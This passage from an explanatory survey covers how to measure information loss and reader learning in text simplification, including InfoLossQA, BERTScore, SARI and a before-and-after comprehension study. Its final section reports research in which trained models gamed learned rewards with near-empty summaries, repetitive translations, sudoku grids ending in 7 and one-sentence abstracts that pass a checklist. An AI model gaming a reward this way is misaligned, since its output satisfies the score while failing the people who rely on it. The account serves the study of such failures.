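The correlations for deletion are the best evidence so far for embedding similarity, but they partly reflect length, since the most severe deletions generally came with the biggest cuts. Plain word overlap also did almost as well (−0.695). The texts were single sentences, in which one lost phrase is a large share of the text. Losing the same phrase from a whole document would hardly change the embedding. None of the systems had been trained to maximise BERTScore, so its correlation could weaken for a model that was.

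SARI was much less useful. Its correlation with deletion ranged from −0.275 to 0.267, depending on the system and dataset, so a higher SARI sometimes went with worse deletions.

Substitutions are the hardest errors for both people and programs to detect, and they can be very harmful. For example, changing "nine points" to "nineteen points" gives the wrong number but replaces only one word.

### Asking what the reader can no longer learn

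Another way to find missing information is to write questions that the source answers and the simplified text doesn't. *InfoLossQA* (Trienes, Joseph and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,000 such questions, with answers, for 104 abstracts of medical trials that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had simplified. Three linguistics students wrote the questions, imagining a patient who wanted to understand the trial. Two of them worked independently on each abstract.

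The simplified texts were only 13 percent shorter than the abstracts on average (271 tokens compared with 312), yet each annotator found about five losses per text, almost none of which a length check would detect. About 74 percent of the questions concerned oversimplification, in which the text still mentions something but too vaguely to be useful, and 26 percent concerned deletion. In one example, the abstract reported that exercise with electrical muscle stimulation improved the function of an artery in the arm, but the simplified text said that it improved "arm function".

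Of the questions, 41.7 percent were about methods and only 3.5 percent were about conclusions. A sensible editor would aim for this balance, since most patients can do without the details of how researchers measured something. Deletions were more worrying because a quarter of the questions about them concerned consequences or causes, compared with under 5 percent of the questions about oversimplification.

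People only partly agree on what counts as a loss. Two annotators agreed moderately (alpha of 0.50) on which source sentences had lost something, but much less on which words to mark. So a single annotator's list of losses isn't complete, and a system that finds different losses may still be right.

Trienes and colleagues then tested whether programs could find the losses. Three of the methods were language models prompted with instructions and one example. The fourth used the entailment check described above: it split each source sentence into small facts, tested whether the simplified text entailed each one, and had a language model write questions about the facts that the text neither entailed nor contradicted. Two annotators judged 100 questions from each method. The last column gives the share of human-written questions that each method at least partly recovered.

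| Method | Information missing | Only vaguely present | Not missing | Human questions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32.4% | 30.4% | 37.3% | 18.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 21.4% | 32.5% | 46.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4 | 58.5% | 33.0% | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Facts and entailment | 49.5% | 25.0% | 25.5% | 42.9% |

GPT-4 produced the fewest false alarms but found less than a third of the losses that people had noticed. The entailment method found more, partly because it generated more questions (16.5 per abstract, against 9.6 from the two annotators together), but about a quarter of its questions were false alarms. These are 2023 models, so the figures are a poor guide to current models, but the trade-off between false alarms and missed losses is likely to remain.

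Trienes and colleagues' figures don't support replacing human judges with GPT-4o for the criterion that matters most here, whether the simplified text already answers a question. Human judges' agreement with each other on this was 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance, while GPT-4o's agreement with them was 0.33. Trienes and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o could replace human judges for some criteria, including whether a question is correct.

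More recent work has tried to separate harmful omissions from sensible ones. *OmitEHR*, for example, estimates what a clinician would have included. Judging omissions in a patient leaflet would require a similar estimate of what patients need, but the InfoLossQA annotators often chose different details even though they were all imagining a patient.

### Testing what readers learn

The methods described so far all compare texts. A simplification can keep every fact and still confuse people, or lose several without leaving anyone worse off, and only a test with readers can show whether either has happened. Trienes and colleagues report that the comprehension study in *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?* found deletions to be a major cause of poorer comprehension. *RepQA* used a language model in place of readers, which is cheaper but doesn't show what a patient would understand.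 *Keep it Simple* tested people but mainly measured their speed.

Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEGAIN*, tested readers both before and after they read a text. The first test matters because readers can answer some questions from general knowledge, and a text shouldn't get credit for those. Each topic had six questions, with "I do not know" as an option. Readers answered them, read the text, then answered them again from memory. Raw gain is the increase in the share of correct answers. Normalised gain divides it by the room for improvement:

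$$g = \frac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{1 - \text{before}}$$

A reader who goes from three correct answers to five has a raw gain of 0.33 and a normalised gain of 0.67.

In the first experiment, 30 science and engineering undergraduates each read about 30 research topics, ten in news articles, ten in scientific abstracts and ten in social media posts. Each of three groups read a given topic in a different format.

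| Format | Correct after reading | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| News article | 80.3% | 168 seconds |
| Abstract | 75.2% | 92 seconds |
| Social media post | 48.6% | 36 seconds |

People learned much less from the posts, which left out most of the answers. The gains from news articles and abstracts didn't differ significantly, although the articles took almost twice as long to read. Taking the questions from the abstracts probably favoured that format, and science undergraduates may find abstracts easier than most people do.

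Soós and colleagues then used the measure to improve a model. Testing every candidate article on people would have been too expensive, so they built a simulated reader. A language model read an article, wrote a short note of what it remembered, and answered the questions from the note alone. They fine-tuned a small model on articles from which the simulated reader had learned something. They compared it with an "agentic" news generator, which used the same base model with a stronger way of prompting. The results from human readers cover 20 topics.

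| Generator | Before | After | Raw gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 0.410 | 0.855 | 0.446 | 0.719 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.424 | 0.881 | 0.457 | 0.777 |
| p-value of the difference | – | 0.032 | 0.695 | 0.048 |

This is weak evidence of better learning. The difference in raw gain is only 0.011 and could easily be chance. Normalised gain is higher for the fine-tuned model, but this measure is unstable for readers who already know a lot. For someone who starts with five correct answers out of six, one more gives a normalised gain of 1 and one fewer gives −1. The comparison also can't show that choosing articles with the simulated reader caused any improvement, because the agentic generator was not fine-tuned.

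In a separate comparison, people preferred the fine-tuned model's articles 87 percent of the time, but correct answers after reading rose by less than three percentage points. So asking people which version they like could greatly overstate how much more they learn from the one they prefer.

The automatic scores that Soós and colleagues tested, including BERTScore and ratings by a language model, were poor substitutes for normalised gain, as none had a rank correlation with it above 0.30. The simulated reader's scores predicted which generator would do better overall, but not on which topics. Soós and colleagues recommend using the simulated reader only for development, and warn that a model trained directly on its scores could overfit to the questions or to the simulator's quirks. For instance, the model could repeat the likely answers and neglect everything else.

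### When the richer scores become rewards

Scores that measure content can fail in the same way as reading grades. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) trained models on rewards learned from human annotations. One reward was a faithfulness classifier, which judged whether a news article supported its summary, with 79 percent accuracy on validation data. The shortest summary in its training data had seven tokens, so its scores for shorter summaries were unpredictable. After reinforcement learning, more than 90 percent of the summaries had two tokens or fewer.

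A reward that checks whether the article supports the summary, but not whether the summary covers the article, can give a near-empty summary a high score, because such a summary makes almost no claims that could be unsupported. Scoring a two-word control text before training would have revealed this weakness.

BLEURT, the learned translation metric, failed to detect repetition. When Pang and colleagues used it to train a German-to-English translation model, the model's average BLEURT score on the test set rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but its translations of long inputs became increasingly repetitive. Those in which over 40 percent of the three-word sequences were repeats averaged 42.7 on BLEURT, while those with under 20 percent averaged 42.3. The metric had never learned to penalise repetitive translations because very few had appeared in its training data. Even a large KL penalty didn't solve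 the problem.

A model can exploit a score learned from annotations even when few of the annotations are wrong. Pang and colleagues showed this with sudoku, where a program can check every answer. They trained a classifier to recognise valid grids, but 0.05 percent of its training examples were invalid grids ending in 7 that they had labelled as valid. The classifier was 99.3 percent accurate on test data. A model trained to maximise the classifier's score ended about 85 percent of its grids with a 7, and fewer than 15 percent of its solutions were valid. High accuracy on ordinary examples therefore doesn't make a score safe to optimise, because training pushes the model towards the rare examples that the score gets wrong.

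Checklists can also give high scores to text that says little. In *ACTG-ARL*, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write artificial biology abstracts with eight requested properties, such as the research area, the organism and the type of experiment. Another language model read each abstract and identified its properties, and the reward was the share that matched the request. The model began to write abstracts of a single sentence. One 16-word abstract that mentions an experiment on memory in fruit flies scored 8 out of 8.

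That sentence contains no result, and real abstracts in the dataset average about 300 tokens. But a hint was enough to satisfy each checklist item. The words "experimentally evaluated" satisfied the item for laboratory work, and naming the fruit fly satisfied both the item for the organism and the item requiring the sample to rely on "cell/animal replicates". The model was writing new text rather than simplifying a source, so it had no source content to drop. A simplification reward with items such as "mentions side effects" would be open to the same exploit, since "The study looked at side effects" would satisfy that item.

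Hu and colleagues saw the problem in MAUVE, a held-out measure that compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of real ones. It fell sharply as the reward rose. To fix this, they combined the reward with imitation of longer abstracts. For each request, they had the model from before reinforcement learning write nine abstracts, kept the one with the best checklist score, and trained the new model to imitate it. They weighted imitation heavily at first and less as training went on. The resulting model did about as well on the checklist as the one that had exploited it, and its MAUVE score stayed high.

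The checklist score is not independent evidence in that comparison, because it was used both as the reward and to choose abstracts to imitate. MAUVE is better evidence that the model stopped writing one-line abstracts, but it compares whole collections of abstracts, so it can't show whether any particular one makes sense. For simplification, more specific checklist items would help. "One in ten people on the drug felt dizzy" is much harder to satisfy with a hint than "mentions side effects", although a model could still pass by listing facts without explaining them.
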